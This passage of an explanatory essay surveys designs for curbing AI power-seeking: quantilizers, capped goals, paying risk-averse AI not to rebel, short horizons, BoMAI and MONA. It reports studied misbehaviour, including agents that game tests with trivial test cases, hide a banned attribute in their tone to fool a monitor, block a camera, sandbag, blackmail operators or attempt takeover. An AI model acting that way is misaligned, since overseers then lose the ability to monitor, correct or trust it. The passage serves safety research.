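With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose that people in charge of the paperclip factory would try to seize other factories one time in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer then does so at most one time in 10,000, however high the plan scores, whereas a maximizer would do it every time. The bound holds for any kind of harm, so nobody has to list the harms in advance. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is probably safe even if nobody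 has inspected any of them.

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest possible expected utility when no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution. It does so by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as that limit allows.

Quantilizers suit finishable goals particularly well, if the designer handles ties carefully. Suppose 30 per cent of trusted actions complete the task and the rest fail. Turner defines quantilizers so that tied actions share their probability in the trusted proportions. A 0.01-quantilizer then spreads its choice over all the successful actions, and no action becomes more than about 3.3 times as likely as before, instead of 100 times. Given Bostrom's doubts, though, no two actions have exactly the same chance of success. The agent would have to round its estimates, or tiny differences in certainty would decide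 which actions reached the top hundredth.

### Where the bound gives little protection

Multiplying a risk is tolerable only if the original risk is small enough. Suppose one trusted action in a hundred is harmful, and the harmful ones score highest. A 0.01-quantilizer then chooses only among those and does harm every time. The bound still holds, since 100 times 1 per cent is 100 per cent, but it no longer rules anything out. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from, and the guarantee depends entirely on the answer. Turner counts quantilizers among the "retargetable" decision rules, to which the results about power-seeking apply. The protection comes from what people rarely do, so a starting distribution spread evenly over every possible outcome would provide very little of it.

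Another weakness is that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, as MIRI's summary notes. This can happen, for example, if the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately. With q = 0.01, each step can become up to 100 times likelier than it was among people, so a three-step plan can become up to a million times likelier. Quantilizing over whole plans keeps the limit at 100, but then the designers need a distribution of whole plans that they trust.

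Hard tasks create a more basic conflict. If only one human attempt in a billion would solve a problem, an agent that solves it reliably needs a q of about a billionth, and the bound then allows a billionfold increase in harm. The designer also has to find those rare attempts. At q = 0.01, it is enough to sample a few hundred actions and rank them, but nobody can sample billions of actions for every decision. In a comment thread at Forethought, a research organisation, one of the researchers behind a proposal for risk-averse AI called training a quantilizer an open problem. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues against weaker optimization in general, because it limits planning even where planning is harmless, which would probably reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

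The proof also assumes that whatever the utility function omits is harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considered the case where it could also be good. Suppose factory workers spend an hour a day on fire inspections, which prevent large losses but don't count in the utility function. A quantilizer that copies only the most productive days may drop the inspections. Carey proved that if omitted benefits can be unlimited but omitted harms can't, either plain imitation or plain maximizing has a better guarantee than quantilizing. If both can be unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

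Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately bad rewards. In Mountain Car, the aim is to reach a finish line quickly, but the agent earns reward for being far to the right. In Hopper, a robot should hop forward but earns reward for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the reward is the game's score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick the designer doesn't want. Each task had between 380 and 3,835 recordings of human play, and the quantilizers learned by copying the best-scoring fraction of them.

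Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three tasks, scoring well on the written reward and badly on the true one. For example, the hopper leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than this every time. They beat plain imitation substantially only in Hopper, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only one to which the guarantee applied. So the experiments are decent evidence that quantilizing beats maximizing a bad reward, but much weaker evidence that it beats copying people.

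### Too much is as bad as too little

Many capped objectives treat everything above the cap as equally good. A homeostatic goal has a target, and the agent loses points for missing it in either direction, much as a body can be too hot or too cold. The simplest version scores a quantity x by its squared distance from a target T:

score = −(x − T)²

An agent with such a goal has no use for unlimited amounts of x. This alone doesn't answer Bostrom, whose machine must make *exactly* one million paperclips and so already loses by making more. The formula even shows where a motive for control survives. The expected score is

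−(average of x − T)² − (variance of x)

so an agent that hits its target on average still gains by making x less variable. Take a machine that keeps a room at 20 °C. If the temperature typically strays by one degree, it scores −1. If it seals the windows and halves the fluctuation, it scores −0.25. If it takes over the building's power supply and locks everyone out, it might cut the fluctuation to a tenth of a degree and score −0.01. People who open doors are a disturbance to be rid of, as far as this formula is concerned.

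A target range weakens the motive to expand. If the machine gets full marks anywhere between 18 and 22 °C, and the temperature follows a bell curve with a typical error of one degree, it fails about 5 per cent of the time. With the windows sealed, it fails less than once in 10,000 times, so the takeover can improve its results by almost nothing. As with recounting, the remaining motive is tiny, but some disadvantage of expanding must still outweigh it.

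Designers can penalize hoarding by setting targets for the agent's resources too. An agent that should hold a certain amount of money, electricity and computing power scores worse if it hoards any of them, so its objective is power-averse for those resources. Having many targets also gives it other things to do besides perfecting one. A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 12* similarly says that people make sure they have enough food and warmth, and reconsider the balance only when something goes wrong. The agent gains nothing by exceeding a target on the list, but the design assumes that the list covers every useful form of power, and influence over people is harder to measure than electricity.

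### Aiming for a range without maximizing

Even a homeostatic agent usually maximizes its closeness to the target. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that maximizes nothing. Its goal is an "aspiration", which is a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of one or more quantities. For example, the instruction to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each becomes a set of acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and money. The agent never merges the quantities into a single score, and it treats all results inside the set as equally good.

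With a single quantity, the method works roughly as follows. The agent works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected total it could still reach after each action. Suppose it should make ten paperclips on average. It may pick any action it likes, say one that leads to between 12 and 20. Since that is too many, it pairs the action with one that errs the other way and leads to between 0 and 6. It aims for 12 if it takes the larger action and for 6 if it takes the smaller one, and takes the larger one with probability 2/3:

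(2/3 × 12) + (1/3 × 6) = 10

After each action, the agent observes the result, sets a new aspiration that it can still reach, and repeats the procedure. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals fall within the original set if any policy could have achieved this. The number of calculations needed to prepare for a task grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states.

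Such an agent entirely lacks the motive Bostrom describes, because if the expected total is already acceptable, it gains nothing by recounting or building another factory. A designer can also set acceptable probabilities directly, such as at least a 95 per cent chance of finishing the job and at most a 0.1 per cent chance of injuring anyone, provided that some policy can achieve both. If the designer asks only for an expected total above some minimum, the agent starts out as a satisficer. But its aspirations can narrow over time and acquire an upper limit, so Dima and colleagues expect it to avoid maximizing in more situations than a satisficer would.

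The guarantee covers only the average, so an agent aiming for ten paperclips could toss a coin to decide between making none and making twenty. It could also seize factories, as long as the expected total came out right. Dima and colleagues therefore add safety criteria for choosing among the acceptable actions. The agent can favour actions that make the total less variable, stay close to what people normally do, or leave it less able to throw the world into disorder if it malfunctioned. The researchers advise against fully optimizing for any one criterion, since that would bring back the extreme optimization they want to avoid. Instead, they suggest using the criteria to weight a random choice.

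The proof assumes that the agent has a correct model of a finite world that never returns to an earlier state, and that it always knows which state it is in. The last assumption rules out the doubts about cameras and memories that Bostrom's argument starts from. An aspiration that tolerates some failure should make an agent less sensitive to such doubts, but the theorem doesn't cover an agent that has them.

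### When someone threatens the result

Some goals can be undone after they are achieved. If the goal is to have made a million paperclips at some point, nobody can undo the agent's success, but if the goal is for a million paperclips to exist permanently, the agent has to protect them from anyone who wants the steel. The amount of power it needs then depends on how strong its rivals are, and capping the number of paperclips doesn't limit that amount.

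A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the agent keeps its paperclips with probability k/(k + r), where k is its own strength and r is a rival's. Each unit of its own strength lowers its payoff by 0.0001 of the value of success. The agent's best choice is then k = √(r/0.0001) − r, or zero if that expression is negative.

| Rival's strength (r) | Agent's best strength (k) | Chance of keeping the paperclips |
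|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.90 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The paperclips are the same in every row, but the agent wants nine times as much power against a rival of strength 100 as against one of strength 1. The agent gives up only when the rival is so strong that resistance isn't worth the effort. Two agents with modest, finishable goals can also drive each other to seek more power, since each one's defences threaten the other. People who might melt the paperclips down, or switch off the machine that guards them, are rivals in the same sense.

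Agents that don't maximize have a version of the same problem. If a rival cuts the quiet plan's chance of success from 0.97 to 0.6, a satisficer with a standard of 0.95 must reject it and look for a plan with better defences. The same is true of an aspiration-based agent that must keep its paperclips with at least 0.95 probability. A quantilizer will respond roughly as the people it imitates would, which is reassuring only if those people don't tend to arm themselves when someone threatens what they own.

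## What if extra resources soon stop being worth much to the agent?

An agent that guards a finished result wants power because power makes the result more certain. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill try to use that desire for certainty to discourage rebellion. They propose training AI systems to value each extra dollar or hour of computing time less than the last, and then paying them. A system with a small, reliable income would have little to gain from attempting a takeover and could lose that income if the attempt failed.

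The proposal is a second line of defence for systems that turn out to have goals their developers didn't want. Such a system could want only paperclips, rather than money for its own sake, as long as it values a few hundred dollars' worth of them nearly as much as a universe full.

### A utility curve that flattens

Thornley and MacAskill recommend this utility function:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth in dollars, including the present value of payments it expects later, and α (alpha) sets how quickly the curve flattens. Utility is 0 at $0 and approaches 1 without reaching it. In their main example α is 0.01, so the first $69 brings the agent halfway to 1, and every further $69 halves the remaining distance.

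An agent is risk-averse if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. With α at 0.01, the agent takes a sure $40 (utility 0.330) over a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing (expected utility 0.316), although the flip pays $50 on average. It would still choose the flip over a sure $30.

Economists call this pattern constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent makes the same choices however rich it is. If it has w dollars and gains x more, its distance from maximum utility is e^(−αw) × e^(−αx). The first factor is the same for every option, so it can't change which option is best. A human millionaire might happily flip a coin for $100, but this agent is as cautious with a million dollars as with one, so accumulating wages doesn't make it bolder.

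### What it costs to prevent a rebellion

Suppose the agent thinks a rebellion has a 0.50 chance of success. Success would bring it vast resources and failure would leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, its developers promise it x dollars, and it thinks there is a 0.51 chance that they will keep their word. However large the prize for rebelling, its utility is at most 1, so rebellion is worth about 0.50. The two options are equally good when

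0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) = 0.50

e^(−0.01x) = 0.01/0.51 = 1/51

x = 100 × ln 51 ≈ 393.18

Any promised payment above $393.18 is therefore enough, and Thornley and MacAskill put the figure at about $394. If the agent discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, that is equivalent to a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying each copy of the same system, because copies might not care about one another's income.

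More generally, if the agent expects payment with probability p and a successful rebellion with probability q, the promise must exceed

x = (1/α) × ln(p/(p − q))

The table applies this formula to an agent that is 99 per cent sure of being paid. It also shows what a risk-neutral agent, whose utility is proportional to its wealth, would require.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment the risk-averse agent requires | Share of the prize a risk-neutral agent requires |
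|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $70 | 51% |
| 0.90 | $240 | 91% |
| 0.98 | $460 | 99% |
| 0.989 | $690 | 99.9% |
| Above 0.99 | No payment is enough | More than the whole prize |

No payment works in the last row because utility never exceeds 1. Even an infinite payment makes cooperation worth only 0.99, the probability of receiving it. Once the agent thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than its developers are to pay, raising the offer can't help.

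This agent's utility rises with every dollar, so gaining power wouldn't hurt it, and it would accept the universe if someone handed it over. The risk of losing its income deters it from trying to seize power. Like Bostrom's paperclip machine, it cares more about certainty than about further wealth. It therefore cooperates as long as that is the surer option, but it would favour a takeover that was safer than trusting people.

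Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful systems might be too confident of success to bargain. They hope to make deals with weaker systems first, including the same systems at earlier stages of training. Developers could pay these weaker systems to reveal unwanted goals or to do safety research that helps with their successors.

### Too much caution, or too little

A more risk-averse agent is cheaper to keep from rebelling, but it is also more tempted by petty theft. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with it. With risk aversion α at 0.01, cooperation is worth 0.50 and theft only 0.09, so the agent cooperates. With α at 0.1, $10 already gives it most of its maximum utility, so theft is worth 0.63 against 0.51 for cooperation, and it steals. The agent switches to stealing at an α of about 0.072.

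There is more room to lower α. With α at one millionth, the agent is almost risk-neutral about sums of $1,000, yet paying it about $3.93 million would still stop it from rebelling at the original odds. That is a wage of roughly $1,000 a day, which could be a bargain for the labour of a machine more capable than any person.

Alex Mallen makes a related case in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). If a system acquires an unintended preference that takes few resources to satisfy, its developers can satisfy it and so remove a reason for the system to work against them. For example, they could give high marks to a system that mainly wants them whenever it behaves safely. Thornley and MacAskill considered paying systems in points like these, which cost nothing, but decided against it because a system that cares about points might also care about paperclips, which points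 can't buy. Money and computing time are useful for almost any goal.

The limit in the table's last row also applies to preferences that take few resources to satisfy. If seizing the computer that records the marks would protect them more reliably than good behaviour would, the system has a reason to seize it, however few resources the marks require.

### Training language models to be risk-averse

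Nobody can safely train a system on real opportunities to take over the world, so developers would have to train it on small gambles and rely on its caution carrying over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether it does. Thornley co-authored that paper and the follow-up below. Thornley and MacAskill argue that risk aversion is a broad target that is easy to reward accurately.

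Zhang and colleagues used several methods to make Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, choose cautiously at low stakes. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked answers that apply the utility formula. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to favour the cautious one over the one with the highest average winnings. Activation steering leaves the trained model unchanged and adds a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it answers. According to Thornley and MacAskill, the caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes.

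Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, repeated the fine-tuning with 1,000 worked answers and the preference training with 600 pairs, on four newer open models. They compared these methods with one that uses no gambling questions like those in the test. For this method, they wrote a first-person description of a cautious character, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model with this description in its prompt served as the teacher. The student, without the description, repeatedly answered 960 open-ended questions about uncertain decisions, and training pushed its choice of words towards the teacher's, a process called distillation.

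One test question offers an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000, with a loss of $70,000 if the chosen gamble fails. An agent with α at 0.01 chooses the smaller prize, because both prizes are worth almost the same to it and the smaller one comes with a lower chance of the loss. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched this agent's choice, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes.

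| Model | Untrained | Worked answers | Preference pairs | Best distilled character | Same character in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44 | 69 | 47 | 54 | 85 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10 | 66 | 11 | 86 | 87 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 | 19 | 43 | 39 | 86 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14 | 47 | 13 | 91 | 88 |

All four models could act cautiously when given the description, but no training method made all of them do so without it. Distillation worked very well on the Gemma models and poorly on the Qwen models. The comparison also favors distillation, because the table shows its best result from the twelve descriptions Dhoot and colleagues tried, while they ran each of the other methods once.

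How cautiously a model chose also depended on the stakes. After fine-tuning on worked answers, Gemma-4-31B chose cautiously 59 per cent of the time at medium stakes but only 34 per cent at astronomical stakes, where caution matters most. Replacing 300 of the 1,000 training questions with ones in which several options tied for best raised those figures to 90 and 87 per cent. The same change didn't help Qwen3.8-27B. The distilled Gemma-4-31B was even more cautious at astronomical stakes than at medium ones, but its training questions had ranged from trivial stakes to enormous ones, so this is little evidence about whether caution learned on small gambles would carry over to large ones.

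The caution also spread unevenly to other resources. In the best distilled Gemma-4-31B, cautious choices about computing time rose from 23 to 81 per cent. Choices about saving lives didn't change, and choices about a user's money hardly did. The result for users' money partly matches the description, in which the model is cautious with its own resources and follows users' wishes about theirs.

Dhoot and colleagues then changed the form of the questions by placing the choice in a longer document, having the model act through a software tool, replacing numbers with words such as "likely", or asking it to divide a budget. The distilled Qwen models now made the right choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, far more often than after the other kinds of training. One possible reason is that models were told to think briefly in the original test but could write out long calculations in these.

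The distilled Gemma-4-31B made the opposite error, refusing the gamble in all 64 questions where the right answer was to accept a favourable one. When asked to divide a budget, it never put anything into the gamble, and it usually answered without any calculation. Its 91 per cent in the table may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to gamble. An agent like that might resist the temptation of very large gains but be too timid for ordinary work, or too fond of small, certain gains.

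Distillation also made the models more likely to take a smaller reward now over a larger one later. Averaged over the twelve descriptions, the rate rose from 7 to 26 per cent in Gemma-4-31B and from 33 to 72 per cent in Qwen3.8-27B. Distilling an unrelated character, the keeper of a small-town mineral collection, produced about half as large a rise in Qwen3.8-27B, so the caution can't explain all of that model's rise. Gemma-4-31B showed no such rise with the unrelated character.

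These experiments show that developers can change how a model answers questions about hypothetical money. A model that chooses modest sums in those answers might still choose differently when it has a real chance to escape.

### Would anyone want to employ it?

Thornley and MacAskill argue that a risk-averse system could still make the bold bets that research and business often require, because the aversion applies to the system's own resources and its employer can decide what to reward. Most hedge-fund traders, for example, are cautious with their own wealth, but their bonuses encourage them to take risks with the fund's money. A rich agent also won't necessarily stop working, because the flattening curve describes how the agent chooses between gambles, not how much it dislikes effort.

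Training may blur that distinction. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that ordinary training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness makes models more risk-averse. The added caution affected the models' economic forecasts and persisted under prompts meant to counteract it. Caution that developers train on purpose could spread to other tasks in the same way. However, after distillation, the average scores of Dhoot and colleagues' models on a test of general knowledge stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the untrained models' scores.

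Payment could even make a misaligned system more useful, because it might otherwise do poor work on purpose. Suppose a safety task would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 per cent, and it keeps its pay if the rebellion fails. The payment must then satisfy

0.49 + 0.51 × u(x) = 0.50

For the agent with α at 0.01, x is about $2. A risk-neutral agent would want nearly 2 per cent of the universe.

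This works only if the employer can tell good work from bad, which is hard in alignment research. Thornley and MacAskill suggest audits, criticism by other AI systems, and bonuses that developers pay once they can judge the work. Delaying payment by five years raises the earlier $393 to about $633 if the agent discounts money at 10 per cent a year, and to nearly $3,000 at 50 per cent. The short-term preference in Dhoot and colleagues' models could therefore make delayed bonuses much more expensive, though still affordable.

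### Rivals and broken promises

If a few hundred dollars can buy the agent's loyalty, a rival might try to buy it too, but the rival can't win by offering more. An agent that sees a 51 per cent chance of $394 from its developers will refuse a 50 per cent chance of the entire universe from someone else. Thornley and MacAskill expect developers to be more credible than rivals, because developers can build a record of paying and any secret offer from outside might be a test.

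Threats are harder for the agent to dismiss than bribes. If it has $1,000, losing everything is about 22,000 times as bad for it as gaining the universe is good, so a rival who could credibly threaten its savings would have a lot of influence over it. Developers can also stop its wages, and they can usually see more of what it does, so their threat may be more convincing. They have less of an advantage if a rival has broken into their systems.

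The scheme depends on trust, since a larger offer can't make up for a low chance of payment. If the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that its developers will pay, no offer will deter it from a rebellion that it thinks is more than 40% likely to succeed. It has reason to doubt them because they control almost everything it sees, they and their users are likely to make fake offers, and society might change beyond recognition before a delayed payment falls due. Thornley and MacAskill recommend actually paying AI systems during training and use, keeping one channel free of fake offers, and setting up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests. Small payments make the promise easier to believe, because the agent can see that keeping it costs its developers very little.

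### Fear of catastrophe

The agent's utility curve flattens for gains but drops steeply for losses. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an agent that scores the world by the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. With α at 0.01, it would give up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Such an agent might try to take over just to prevent large losses.

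They answer with another calculation, which adds to the original choice an independent 20 per cent chance of 2,000 red paperclips that only a successful rebellion would prevent. Rebelling leaves a 10 per cent chance of this disaster, and cooperating leaves the full 20 per cent. But in just over half of the disasters that follow cooperation, the agent has its $394 and can make 394 blue paperclips, which cuts the loss to about a fiftieth. Cooperating is therefore equivalent to a slightly less than 10 per cent chance of a full disaster, so the agent still cooperates.

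The margin is small, and the agent must be able to spend its pay during the disaster. Thornley and MacAskill also concede that an instruction could multiply a very small risk a thousandfold. The agent would then obey only if it were more than 99.9 per cent sure of receiving and spending its pay in a disaster. They advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal such as maximizing welfare without constraints, because the agent might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate.

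### Could the agent talk itself out of it?

Thornley and MacAskill think it is unwise to prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe, but they see nothing in this preference that would push a rational agent to give it up. The agent maximizes expected utility, so no series of trades, each of which it accepts, can leave it worse off for certain.

It also resists a common argument against caution, that good bets become safe when one takes many of them. Suppose a person is offered a choice between a sure $40 and a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, a hundred times. Flipping every time beats the sure $4,000 in about 97 cases out of 100, so even a cautious person might decide to flip. The agent with α at 0.01 values each flip at about $38, however many there are. It values a hundred flips at about $3,800, so it still takes the sure $4,000. The same reasoning applies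 when many copies of the agent each face the choice once.

Real systems can only approximate the formula, which may leave them vulnerable to such arguments. Thornley and MacAskill reply that changing an agent's preferences wouldn't improve its limited ability to calculate. But an agent could also change how it values money while keeping its deeper goals. Thornley and MacAskill expect training in risk aversion to shape those goals, because a rational agent that knows what money can buy will be cautious with money only if its goals make caution sensible. But what money can buy may look different at larger scales. If the agent discovered that what it most wanted cost a billion dollars, and nothing cheaper would do, a few hundred dollars would be worthless to it, and a gamble on taking over could become attractive without any change in its goals.

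## Does a deadline or a short horizon remove the motive?

A time-limited objective counts only what happens before a set time or within one episode, meaning a single run of a task. The deadline is meant to leave an agent little to gain from seizing power, because power takes time to acquire and even longer to be worth the effort.

### How long power takes to pay for itself

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step from ordinary work. It can instead spend n steps gaining power, with no reward in the meantime, and then earn m per step. Over a horizon of T steps, ordinary work earns T and gaining power first earns m(T − n). Power therefore pays when

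T > mn/(m − 1)

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step by working, and can spend ten steps gaining power that triples this reward. Gaining power first earns more only if more than 15 steps remain. With 14 steps left, the agent earns 14 by working throughout and 12 by gaining power first. With 16 steps left, it earns 16 by working throughout and 18 by gaining power first.

An agent with no deadline but a discount factor γ gets 1/(1−γ) from ordinary work and γⁿ × m/(1−γ) from gaining power first. Power then pays when

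γ > m^(−1/n)

| Steps needed to gain power (n) | Reward afterwards (m) | Power pays if the horizon exceeds | Power pays if the discount factor exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 110 steps | 0.991 |
| 10 | 3 | 15 steps | 0.896 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10.01 steps | 0.501 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 steps | 0.333 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.001 steps | 0.001 |

A deadline can remove the motive to gain power entirely, but discounting does so only if the discount factor is zero, which makes the agent ignore everything after the current step. If gaining power takes ten steps and the agent has only ten, it has no time left to use that power, however large the reward would be. An agent that halves the value of reward at every step will still spend ten steps gaining power if that multiplies its reward by more than 1,024, as control of the world's factories might.

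Both kinds of protection depend on n. The designer can choose the horizon, but n depends on the agent's abilities and on how well other people guard their property. If the agent finds an unprotected password, n might be 1, and tripling its reward is then worthwhile even with only two steps left. A short horizon therefore protects people only while power is slow to gain, and a more capable agent will usually gain it faster.

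The calculation also assumes that the agent gives up reward while it gains power. That may not be true if the goal has a cap as well as a deadline. An agent that must make 100 paperclips in 40 steps, and needs only ten steps to make them, can use the other 30 to guard against failure without lowering its score.

### Where to put the limit

A designer can write the deadline into the goal. For example, a factory machine's goal might count only paperclips made before midnight on Friday. On Monday it has most of a week to benefit from extra machines, but its motive to acquire them fades as Friday approaches. With the numbers above (n = 10, m = 3) and 100 steps to work, it would gain by seizing power at any point in the first 85 steps. Nothing that happens after midnight affects its goal, so it then has no reason to resist being switched off, but also no reason to clean up or to stop any other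 systems it has left running.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, mention a 2022 proposal by D. A. Dalrymple to use time-bounded goals so that an agent prefers to shut down after a while. A deadline alone makes the agent indifferent to shutdown. To prefer it, the agent would also need something like a small penalty for continuing to run.

The designer can instead build an agent that runs many times but always values only the current episode. If each episode is one shift at the factory, the agent never has more than one shift to benefit from power, even if it works there for years. But it also places no value on the state in which it leaves the factory for the next shift.

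Developers can also build the limit into training by rewarding each action immediately and never rewarding it for its later consequences. This controls which behaviour training reinforces, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained system cares only about the next step, because a system can pick up longer-term aims in other ways.

### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an agent for which power over the outside world always comes too late to serve its objective, however capable it becomes. The agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator tries to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets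 zero reward for every remaining step. The next episode can't begin until an operator starts it and the door locks again.

BoMAI chooses actions that maximize its total reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until the episode's rewards are final. In the earlier calculation, this makes n longer than the horizon. BoMAI may still have an incentive to gain power inside the room, such as influence over the operator's judgement.

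The agent must also *believe* that outside power is useless, and it starts out knowing nothing. BoMAI considers a vast set of possible models of the world, updates their probabilities with new evidence, and plans with the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and this happens more often when BoMAI expects to learn more from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of the mentor taking an episode falls to zero, that BoMAI's predictions approach the truth for its own behaviour and the mentor's, and that in the long run it earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

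Accurate predictions alone do not make the agent safe. In one model, the reward might be the number the operator types, and in another, the number stored in the computer's memory. Both models predict the same rewards until someone tampers with the memory. But an agent that plans with the second model might try to trick the operator into starting some process outside the room that later changes the stored number.

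The remedy is to favour models that use little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's starting probability by β (beta), a number below 1. With β at 0.5, a model that needs ten extra cells starts out 1,024 times less probable. A model that follows events outside the room should need extra cells, because a model of the room alone can treat the rest of the world as frozen until the door opens. By the safety theorem, BoMAI will eventually plan only with models in which it cannot use the outside world to raise its current reward, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

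The proof relies on two large assumptions. The first is that the true model of the world is in BoMAI's collection, which makes the collection so big that no real computer could run the algorithm. The second is that, among sufficiently accurate models, every one that involves the dangerous outside influence needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues argue for the second assumption but don't prove it. Their evidence is that, among the better programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea that bigger systems take more memory to model, which is much weaker than the specific claim the proof needs.

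The theorem also doesn't establish how many episodes BoMAI needs before it becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early on that opening the door ends the rewards, long before it can model the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible but not part of the proof. They also discuss blackmail, in which BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it the maximum reward. They think the threat would be weak because the operator could defeat it by doing nothing once outside.

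The sealed room does show that instrumental convergence can fail even for a very capable agent. But it does so by preventing most of the uses people want agents for, such as running software or dealing with customers directly.

### One step at a time, with a judge who looks ahead

An agent that acts directly in the world can't rely on a door to delay its influence. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut the horizon to a single step instead and leave the foresight to a judge. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its total discounted reward, whereas MONA trains it to maximize

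reward now + approval now

Approval is the judge's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The judge can be a person, another AI system or a slow research project, but must not wait to see how the action turns out.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its current state and current rewards, whereas an ordinary agent also has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Suppose a plan takes ten steps to gain power and produces a reward on the eleventh. Ordinary training can pass credit for that reward back to the first step. Under MONA, the reward for the first step depends only on what the judge thinks of it at the time, so training gives the agent no reason to learn a secret plan. But the judge might approve of an open one. If the judge thinks renting more computers is sensible, MONA will reward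 the agent for doing so.

The experiments looked at cheating that takes at least two steps, each of them necessary. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests, so that bad code could pass. The agent earned high marks in training but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With the same rewards, an agent trained with MONA earned lower marks but wrote better code. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

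In another experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced an agent that almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than is possible without using nationality. It had learned to hide the information in its tone. It wrote favourably about the finances of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned of an "extremely low margin". The MONA agent achieved roughly the best score possible without nationality, and switching nationalities didn't affect its decisions.

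The remaining experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent on a grid earns 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in two blocks for two rewards. With a horizon of one step and a good judge, the agent pushed in one block, as intended. As the horizon grew, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the judge's scores less reliable, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, though, at some horizons the agent finished the task without learning to block the camera.

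The judge must not see results. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the approval score was based on whether that decision was right. Because approval now depended on the outcome, the agent cheated again, learning to write summaries whose tone swayed the fixed copy.

MONA can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that recognizes the expected tests and prints the right answers. An agent trained with MONA may also still plan ahead. A language model trained to predict one word at a time still writes coherent paragraphs, and Farquhar and colleagues note that a model with a "character" of its own might cheat in ways that MONA didn't encourage. MONA also doesn't reward good plans that the judge can't recognize. Their example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played and which baffled expert Go players but later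 turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because its drawbacks would outweigh the danger it removes.

### No preference about how long to run

Elliott Thornley, co-author of the proposal for risk-averse AI, has also proposed an agent that can plan as far ahead as it likes but doesn't care how long it runs. Thornley, Roman and colleagues were the first to train simple agents this way, in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). The agent has preferences between runs of the same length, such as four coins over two by the tenth step, but none between runs of different lengths. Thornley calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

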